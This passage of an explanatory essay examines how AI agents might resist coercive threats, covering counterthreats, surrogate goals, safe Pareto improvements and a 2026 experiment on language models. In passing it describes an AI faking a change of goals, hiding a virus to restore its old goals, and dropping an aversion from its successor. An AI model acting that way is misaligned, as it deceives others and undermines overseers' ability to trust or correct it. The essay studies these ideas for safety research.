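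The rule assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. If they can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and they could fight over which one to choose. Both players also have to accept the rule, and Alice would do much better under Nash's. She might still accept this one if most other agents refused to bargain on any other terms, or if she agreed to it before learning whether she would make the threat or receive it.

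### Threatening to hit back

Bob has his own button, which destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his own. If he is certain to retaliate with it, carrying out her threat costs Alice 2,500 dollars. Baumann adds that it then costs Bob 11,000 dollars, which would leave him in debt. Alice's gain ratio falls from 2 to 0.4, and the threat ratio from 20 to 4.4.

Bob's retaliation can affect Alice's decision even if it isn't certain. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of it, carrying out her threat costs her 1,000 dollars on average, and she needs at least a 50% chance that he will pay. The more it costs her to carry out a threat, the more often Bob can give in without making threats profitable, as the first row of the table above shows.

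However, the button helps Bob little once Alice has threatened him. Paying looks slightly more attractive than before by Baumann's concession ratio, because refusing could now cost Bob 11,000 dollars instead of 10,000. Alice could also restore her gain ratio of 2 by demanding 5,000 dollars. If Bob was sure that both buttons would be pressed if he refused, he would still do better to pay. In Nash's theory, the second button only reduces the amount she can extract from 4,750 dollars to 4,250.

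Bob's counterthreat has a credibility problem too, because after Alice has ruined him, pressing his button costs him another 1,000 dollars and gains him nothing. Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, but this may not be true of AI systems.

The greater danger is escalation. A failed threat now destroys 13,500 dollars instead of 10,500. Alice may also build a bigger button because she can't tell whether Bob built his for defence or to threaten her. Baumann warns that willingness to use counterthreats can lead to especially bad outcomes for both sides. Counterthreats can therefore reduce the number of threats while making each failed threat worse. A target that cares about suffering has a strong reason to retaliate only against the coercer's resources.

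### Coalitions and laws

Bob could ask others to help him punish coercers. Baumann suggests that potential targets could promise to defend each other, and notes in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that ordinary criminal law does something similar. He thinks criminal law works reasonably well, given how much most people dislike risk.

A law can also punish the threat itself, whether or not the coercer carries it out. In the earlier example, Alice gained 400 dollars on average by making a threat that had a 60% chance of success. An average fine of 400 dollars per threat would remove that gain. A fine of 1,000 dollars would deter her even if she was certain that Bob would pay. A counterthreat triggered only by her pressing the button could never do that, and a bigger one would add to the harm if she pressed it, while the fine would not. But somebody has to discover the threat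 and be strong enough to collect the fine, and Alice can make discovery harder by including silence in her demand.

This protection is a public good. Every potential target benefits if extortion isn't worth attempting, so each would like the others to punish it. Baumann expects the most vulnerable agents to contribute the most. He also expects most agents to support such measures as long as they don't know whether they will mainly make threats or receive them. An AI system that was already confident it would never be a target would have little reason to join a coalition against extortion, so potential targets should probably set one up before anyone is powerful enough to be that confident.

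AI systems might form closer alliances than people can, by merging their values. The GreaterWrong page *values handshakes*, which collects posts on this idea, describes how merged systems could present a united front against threats. But merging can also be dangerous. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that agree to value the two goods equally. A stronger system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because they now care enough about thumbtacks to accept a world with no paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser has given up everything it originally wanted, although it chose each change freely.

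### Giving coercers less to work with

Bob could hide how much he cares about animals so that Alice threatens his property instead, which would at least not create suffering. Baumann writes that hiding one's values lowers the concession ratio, but by his own definition, hiding them raises the ratio, because a less effective threat does less harm and so makes giving in look worse by comparison.

Miller and colleagues argue, though, that values are hard to hide, because an agent's actions reveal what it wants unless it acts against its own interests. To hide his concern for animals from Alice, Bob might have to stop helping them, which would sacrifice some of what he was trying to protect. They think concealment would be even harder for a system spread across light years, because its distant parts would have to coordinate the pretence.

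Bob's silence can also reveal that he cares about suffering. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that defends a castle and can't lie. If the castle is strong, the AI says so, and attackers leave it alone. When the AI says nothing, they conclude that the castle is weak and destroy it. Similarly, if agents could prove that they didn't care about suffering, those that didn't would do so, and coercers would target whoever stayed silent. Targets may therefore be safer in a world where nobody can prove such things. But Bob also needs to prove things about himself to convince coercers that he will refuse.

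Bob could also invest in things that Alice can't take, like the PhD in Baumann's example. Baumann doubts that this is very practical, and money is useful to Bob because he can exchange it for other things. The strategy also fails if Alice can demand work, since she could threaten to build a shed unless Bob spends a year using his PhD for her.

Dividing into separate agents would have a similar effect. If Bob became ten agents with 1,000 dollars each, and Alice demanded a tenth of what one of them owned, she could gain only 100 dollars by risking 500. She would need an 83% chance that the agent would pay. But one shed would still horrify all ten, so the split wouldn't reduce the harm to each of them. Baumann suggests ransomware as an example of what can happen when separate targets don't coordinate. He also compares dividing into agents to a political movement having radical and moderate factions,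 which may or may not do better than a united one.

### Changing one's own goals

An agent that could rewrite its goals might make itself stop caring about the hostages. As with Bob and the animals, this doesn't help the hostages if the coercer carries out the threat anyway, and the agent will no longer want to stop the coercer.

Miller and colleagues consider a narrower version for Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the demand. In their example, a stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to rid it of paperclips. A paperclip maximiser might give in if it thought the claim had a one in a trillion chance of being true. The maximiser could stop caring about such unlikely harms when someone uses them as threats. This is less drastic, since it would still care about the paperclips it could realistically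 lose. But coercers who really could cause enormous harm might then have to prove it by causing some of that harm.

The same paper suggests that an AI could give itself a strong aversion to giving in to threats. Suppose Bob makes himself feel that paying a coercer is as bad as losing 15,000 dollars, on top of the payment. He would then refuse Alice's demand for 1,000 dollars even if he was certain that she would respond by building a shed, which he considers as bad as losing 10,000 dollars. If she believed this, she would have no reason to threaten him with one shed.

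But she could threaten him with two, and if he thought two were twice as bad as one, he would give up 20,000 dollars to prevent them. A fixed aversion to giving in therefore encourages larger threats. An unlimited aversion solves that problem, but Bob would then let any catastrophe happen rather than hand over a dollar. He would also need to define giving in precisely enough that it didn't rule out ordinary purchases such as coffee. Miller and colleagues add that an AI might want to remain able to bribe some of its enemies into becoming allies. If two agents dividing 100 dollars both make themselves unable to accept less than 80, neither gets anything.

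A third possibility in the paper is for the AI to get satisfaction from revenge on those who try to mug it. This would make its counterthreats believable, but it carries the same danger as a coercer making itself want to punish refusals.

All these changes work only if others can see them. According to Miller and colleagues, an AI would do even better by convincing others it had changed when it hadn't, so others have good reason to doubt it. The AI could also change sincerely after hiding a virus that would later restore its old goals. It might then have to spend resources searching itself for such a virus, because it couldn't be sure what its earlier self had done.

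An aversion to giving in may reduce the number of threats more reliably than a promise to refuse, because Bob might be tempted to break a promise. But the aversion doesn't protect the animals if a coercer misjudges him and threatens them anyway. A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the harm in that case by giving the coercer something harmless to threaten instead.

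## Redirecting threats to a harmless target

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent negotiate for him and makes it exactly as averse to Alice burning 500 dollars of her own money as it is to her spending 500 dollars on a shed. Alice can demand 1,000 dollars and threaten to burn 500 if the agent refuses. The agent is as likely to pay as if she had threatened to build the shed, so her prospects are the same as before. But if it refuses and she follows through, Alice loses 500 dollars and no animals suffer. Bob loses nothing, because he himself doesn't care whether she burns her money.

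The extra aversion is a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

### What changes and what stays the same

If Bob's agent has a 60% chance of paying, the two threats compare like this:

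| Average result per threat | Alice threatens to build the shed | Alice threatens to burn 500 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | 400 | 400 |
| What Bob pays | 600 | 600 |
| Harm to Bob, by his own values, when Alice follows through | 4,000 | 0 |

Bob pays as often as before. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann accepts that surrogate goals solve only part of the problem, because targets still lose resources to coercers, who may become more powerful as a result.

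A surrogate goal also can't deflect a coercer from something it wants for its own sake. Bandits who want a caravan's goods will still take them. At most, the caravan could persuade the bandits to carry toy guns by promising to treat toy guns as real ones.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out two advantages of surrogate goals over other responses to threats. Unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is. If he offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to guess how much she could otherwise extract from him.

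Bob can combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing threats. Refusal has very bad results when a coercer wrongly expects him to give in, and the surrogate goal could make that mistake harmless. However, a coercer that has misjudged Bob's willingness to give in may not have noticed his surrogate goal either.

### Choosing the surrogate

Baumann's own example of a surrogate goal is to prevent any platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimetres from existing. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so an agent that hates them can pursue its other goals as usual. Burning money is a little more common, so an agent that hated it might waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes to protest against capitalism. To avoid this, Baumann suggests that the agent could object to the surrogate outcome only when someone brings it about as a threat. The agent would then have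 to tell threats from trades, which is difficult for the reasons discussed earlier.

The surrogate should also be independent of the agent's real goals. If someone who wants to stay alive adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a coercer can target both goals with a single death threat. Even if the goals are unrelated, the coercer may threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate outcome that the coercer can make worse without limit. If the agent considers larger spheres worse, a coercer that wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a larger one instead of also threatening the real goal. Burning money has this property, at least until Alice runs out.

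Finally, the surrogate goal should leave the coercer about as well off as before. If coercers gain less from threats, they have a reason to punish targets for adopting surrogate goals, and they would aim that punishment at the real goals. If they gain more, they will make more threats.

Bob could easily make threats more profitable by accident. Carol, the neighbour who hates animal suffering, would destroy 2,000 dollars of Alice's money over a shed but not over some burned banknotes. To keep the two threats equally attractive, Bob's agent should therefore treat burned banknotes as seriously as a shed only if Alice burns 2,500 dollars. Baumann has a similar example, in which death threats are illegal but making platinum spheres isn't. He adds that better mining technology could later make the spheres cheap. The ideal surrogate would therefore adjust so that carrying out the surrogate threat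 always left the coercer as badly off as carrying out the real one.

This becomes harder when many agents have surrogate goals. If ten people abhor the shed and each chooses a different surrogate, Alice would have to threaten them separately, so she may prefer to threaten all ten with one shed. If they all choose the same surrogate although they care about different things, some will make concessions to stop threats that would otherwise not have concerned them. Baumann proposes matching surrogates to real goals, so that agents with similar goals have similar surrogates. But he doesn't know how agents would agree on the matching, and some might do better by breaking it. For example, an agent with an unusual surrogate goal might receive fewer threats.

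Baumann also suggests a more ambitious version, in which the surrogate outcome is something the target wants. Bob's agent might hate Alice giving 500 dollars to an animal sanctuary, so that carrying out her threat would help some animals. But Bob wouldn't want his agent to prevent ordinary donations, so it would have to object only to donations made as threats. Baumann considers this version especially brittle.

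### Why a coercer might still threaten the real goal

If Bob's agent hates both outcomes equally and they are equally easy for Alice to bring about, she has no reason to prefer one threat over the other and might still threaten to build the shed. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against its real goals. The drawback is that if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal, the agent will refuse more of her real threats. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk instead suggests making the surrogate threat slightly easier for her to carry out.

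How much cheaper the surrogate should be depends on things Bob may not know, which Baumann calls the problem of private information in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose Alice has some spare timber, so a shed would cost her only 450 dollars. If Bob thinks it would cost 500 and sets the surrogate to match, she will threaten to build the shed. He could instead have his agent treat a 400-dollar bonfire as seriously as a shed. Alice would then prefer the bonfire, but she would need only a 29% chance of being paid to make a threat worthwhile, compared with 31% for the shed. A larger margin for error therefore makes Bob a more attractive target.

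The error could be much larger if the threat is to create digital suffering. If Bob thinks running the minds would cost Alice 500 dollars but it would really cost her 50, burning money is ten times as expensive as the real threat, and she will ignore the surrogate. The targets that most need a surrogate goal may therefore have the most trouble setting one correctly.

Baumann's other obstacle is credibility. An agent's actions tend to reveal its real goals, but a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect its ordinary behaviour, so an observer will see no evidence that the agent has it. Bob's agent could spend money on preventing bonfires to show that it cares about them, but this would be a waste by Bob's own values.

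Once the agent has adopted a surrogate goal, it also has a reason to keep the goal secret, because it now dreads bonfires and doesn't want anyone to threaten it with them. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. He hopes the problem will be smaller for AI systems, because a coercer might be able to simulate the agent, or the agent's makers could give it the surrogate goal from the start and make its goals visible. Both possibilities depend on one system being able to read another's intentions. That ability is uncertain, and a coercer would also rely on it to prove that its threat was serious.

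If Alice doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, she will threaten to build the shed, as she would have done anyway. If the agent still responds to that threat as it did before, Bob is no worse off for having tried a surrogate goal.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a general theory that includes surrogate goals as a special case. Under this theory, a change is a safe Pareto improvement if every party is certain to do at least as well as it would have without the change, so nobody has to estimate how the original conflict would have gone.

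In one example, two countries discover oil in the desert between them. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or hold back, and can send an army or only the country's leader. An army easily defeats a country without one, so both representatives will send one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

The countries can do better by telling their representatives to leave the armies at home and treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first country and the second.

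| What the representatives choose | With armies | Leaders only, as the representatives score it | Leaders only, as it really is for the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same numbers in both versions, so they should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, neither country does worse under the new instructions, and if both representatives demand the desert, both countries do much better. In the one equilibrium that treats the countries alike, each representative makes a demand a quarter of the time, so there is a war one time in sixteen. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the countries can see that the change is safe without knowing these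 figures.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their choices. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. A country that left its army at home while the other sent its army would lose badly, so the instructions have to be conditional. Each country tells its representative to play the new game only if the other country has given matching instructions, and otherwise to send the army and demand the desert.

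Bob's surrogate goal is a one-sided version, because only he changes his agent's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the objection that a party able to make binding commitments could commit to whatever suits it best, whether or not the other side benefits. They reply that the other side may be determined to resist any trick that clearly leaves it worse off, as many people are out of a sense of fairness or a wish for revenge. Someone might also want a reputation for resisting coercion, but would gain little from a reputation for resisting changes that hurt nobody.

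Another way to build such improvements is renegotiation, which DiGiovanni and colleagues study. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these conflict, both propose trying to seize power without doomsday devices. They may still fight, but they avoid the worst result.

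The finding that each side would choose such a program assumes that the systems choose their programs independently, can check how each other's program would have responded to different programs, and don't expect their willingness to renegotiate to make the other side bargain harder. The Center wants to examine these assumptions further. It also says that one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

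In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study a version in which the parties promise to let the result of a substitute game decide what they do in the real one, and then play the substitute game. Others can check afterwards whether the parties kept the promise, which might be easier than proving what an AI system wants before the negotiation begins.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

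*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is about AI systems that might cause something worse than human extinction. An AI with a full and accurate description of human values has the information needed to work out the worst possible outcome by those values. If an error reversed the sign of its goal, the AI would pursue that outcome. That outcome would also be the most effective thing for a coercer to threaten.

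One apparent solution is to make the AI believe that the worst possible event is a particular meaningless number appearing on a piece of paper. A coercer would then threaten to write the number down. If an error reversed the AI's goal, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips.

Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would realise that the number is likely to appear only because the AI hates it, and so would leave the aversion out of its successor. He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that removing the aversion wouldn't prevent it. The aversion would then have to be weak enough that the AI didn't spend all its effort on preventing the event.

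Baumann accepts that an agent might want to remove its surrogate goal or replace it with another, but doesn't consider this an insurmountable problem. The agent could commit to keeping its new goals, for instance by caring about keeping them as an end in itself. He admits that it isn't clear how to do this, and that a complete ban on changing goals might also prevent useful changes. An agent with an updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its goals, because it would take surrogate threats seriously if that was part of the best policy.

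Yudkowsky prefers the more basic solution of withholding a full description of human values from an early AI system. If its trainers labelled death and everything worse than death as equally bad, it couldn't identify the outcomes people dread most. A coercer could still learn about these outcomes from people, but threatening them would affect the system no more than threatening to kill people. This seems sensible for an AI with a narrow task, but it would be dangerous in one that negotiated for people, because it might accept a deal that risked mass torture to avoid a slightly higher risk of death.

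### Whether the target would keep bargaining as before

A surrogate goal works only if Bob's side responds to threats of bonfires as it would have responded to threats against sheds. But Bob doesn't mind bonfires, so once Alice has switched to threatening them, he would like his agent to refuse every time. If Alice foresees this, she will go back to threatening sheds. This is the main objection in a critique published in 2021.

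The critique uses a model of bandits and caravans. When the bandits carry real weapons, a caravan gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting. When they carry harmless weapons that the caravan has promised to treat as real, it gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. If a merchant has to choose one policy for every encounter, resisting is better once more than half of the bandits have switched to harmless weapons. If merchants who happen to send stubborn caravans earn more, such caravans will gradually become more common, even if nobody plans it. Bandits who can commit before the merchants decide will therefore do better by keeping their real weapons.

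Oesterheld replied that he, Conitzer and Baumann had already stated this condition, though perhaps not prominently enough. He also thinks the condition is often realistic. If an agent changes its own goals, the new goals guide all its later decisions, so it has no wish to cheat. People could do something similar by sending lawyers to negotiate and paying them according to the modified game. Bob could beg his lawyer never to give in to a bonfire threat, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore him. Oesterheld admits that Bob might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. He also sees a problem if someone spends twenty years deciding how to train an AI while knowing that it will eventually have a surrogate goal.

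In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that Bob should work out how he would respond if only real threats were possible, and commit to responding to surrogate threats in the same way. This is a stronger commitment than treating the two threats alike. The critic agreed that it would solve the problem but had no idea how anyone could make it, since a world without surrogate goals might have developed so differently. The critic found it more realistic for very powerful AI systems, though such systems might also invent the idea without our help.

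The Center on Long-Term Risk now distinguishes two conditions that a coercer might insist on. Under the first, Bob makes the same demands whether or not Alice goes along with the surrogate goal. Under the second, he demands what he would have demanded if he had known from the start that she wouldn't. Bob could meet only the first condition if, for example, he demands 60% of what they are dividing regardless of what Alice does, but only because he expects her to go along, and would have demanded 50% if he had expected her to refuse. The Center doesn't yet know whether the second condition is necessary.

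The answer affects when developers should add a surrogate goal. If the second condition matters, an AI system probably needs its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, because an agent has a reason to choose a reckless policy towards bonfires only if it doesn't yet care about them. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The company could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone, but it would have to ensure that the AI couldn't use the exception to adopt other values.

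Oesterheld has also noted that a safe Pareto improvement is better than a particular default, but someone might do better still with a third option. Bob's surrogate goal is better than bargaining in the ordinary way, but it may not be better than refusing all threats. The parties might also insist on different improvements and have to bargain over which to use, although failing to agree might do less damage than the original conflict.

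### Whether threats would become more common

If toy guns are cheaper than real ones, bandits may attack more caravans. The caravan could insist that an attack with toy guns be almost as expensive for the bandits as one with real guns, just as Bob's agent can insist on a large enough bonfire. But it has to leave the bandits some reason to switch to toy guns, so there may still be a few more attacks.

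In the original example, the surrogate goal would leave Bob worse off only if he received nearly eight times as many threats, because an ordinary threat costs him 4,600 dollars on average, counting both payments and harm, while a surrogate threat costs him 600. The margin is smaller if his agent hardly ever refuses, because most of his losses are then payments, which the surrogate goal doesn't reduce. If the agent has a 95% chance of paying, ordinary threats cost him 1,450 dollars on average and surrogate threats cost him 950, so an increase of a little over 50% in the number of threats would cancel the benefit. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering may accept even that increase, since the additional threats would only cost money.

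Some people doubt that surrogate goals would change much, since humans don't seem to use them. The critic guessed, with about 75% confidence, that they would be a reformulation of things people already do. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Plains Indian warriors could win honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. AI systems might be able to use the idea more widely if they can make commitments that people can't.

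### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They tested whether a language model could learn to respond to a harmless threat exactly as it would to a real one.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its online directory. It threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about him or, in the surrogate version, to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as baking pineapple pizzas, which a sensible agent should ignore. The models answered only whether they would give in, and the researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how likely each answer was.

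The researchers tried three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples. They trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats with the answers it had given to the matching ordinary threats, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. This worked better than training it on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model.

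The third method splits the task into three queries. If Alice threatened to burn 500 dollars, the first query would detect a surrogate threat, and the second would translate it into a threat to build a shed. In the third, the model would decide how to respond to the translated threat, in a new conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. If the first two steps work perfectly, the response has to match the model's response to an ordinary threat, because that is all the model sees when it decides. It can't become bolder on learning that the threat is harmless, which partially answers the 2021 objection. But the model's owner could still choose a more stubborn model, and a capable model that knew how the system worked might suspect that any threat it saw was a translation.

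Fine-tuning came closest to reproducing the models' ordinary responses. The three-step method was nearly as close, and simple prompting was far worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also barely changed responses to ordinary threats.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. One test used 1,216 situations in which a model could stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat. By the researchers' rough estimate, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and simple prompting by a little over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores.

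The comparison between the two better methods is weaker than it looks, because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, the model on which the three-step method worked worst. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, so the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The models also needed changes to their prompts to respond sensibly to threats, even before they were given a surrogate goal. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers changed the prompt to get more varied answers. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the prompt told them not to. The researchers suggest that this comes from the models' training text, because when a character in a story threatens something odd, such as baking nine very salty loaves of bread, the other person usually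 has a reason to mind.

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in April 2026 that the models then available were still mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when it gave them a lot of background.

Real negotiations would also allow more than two responses. If Alice threatened to run negative advertisements, Bob's agent might pay for positive ones to limit the damage. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to a bonfire would be. A real threat may also draw in a third party that has no reason to care about the surrogate.

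The researchers wrote every threat in advance instead of using a live coercer, so a model could respond perfectly to a surrogate threat that no coercer would choose. They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. That test would show whether surrogate goals deflect threats only if the coercer could also inspect the target and choose which threat to make.
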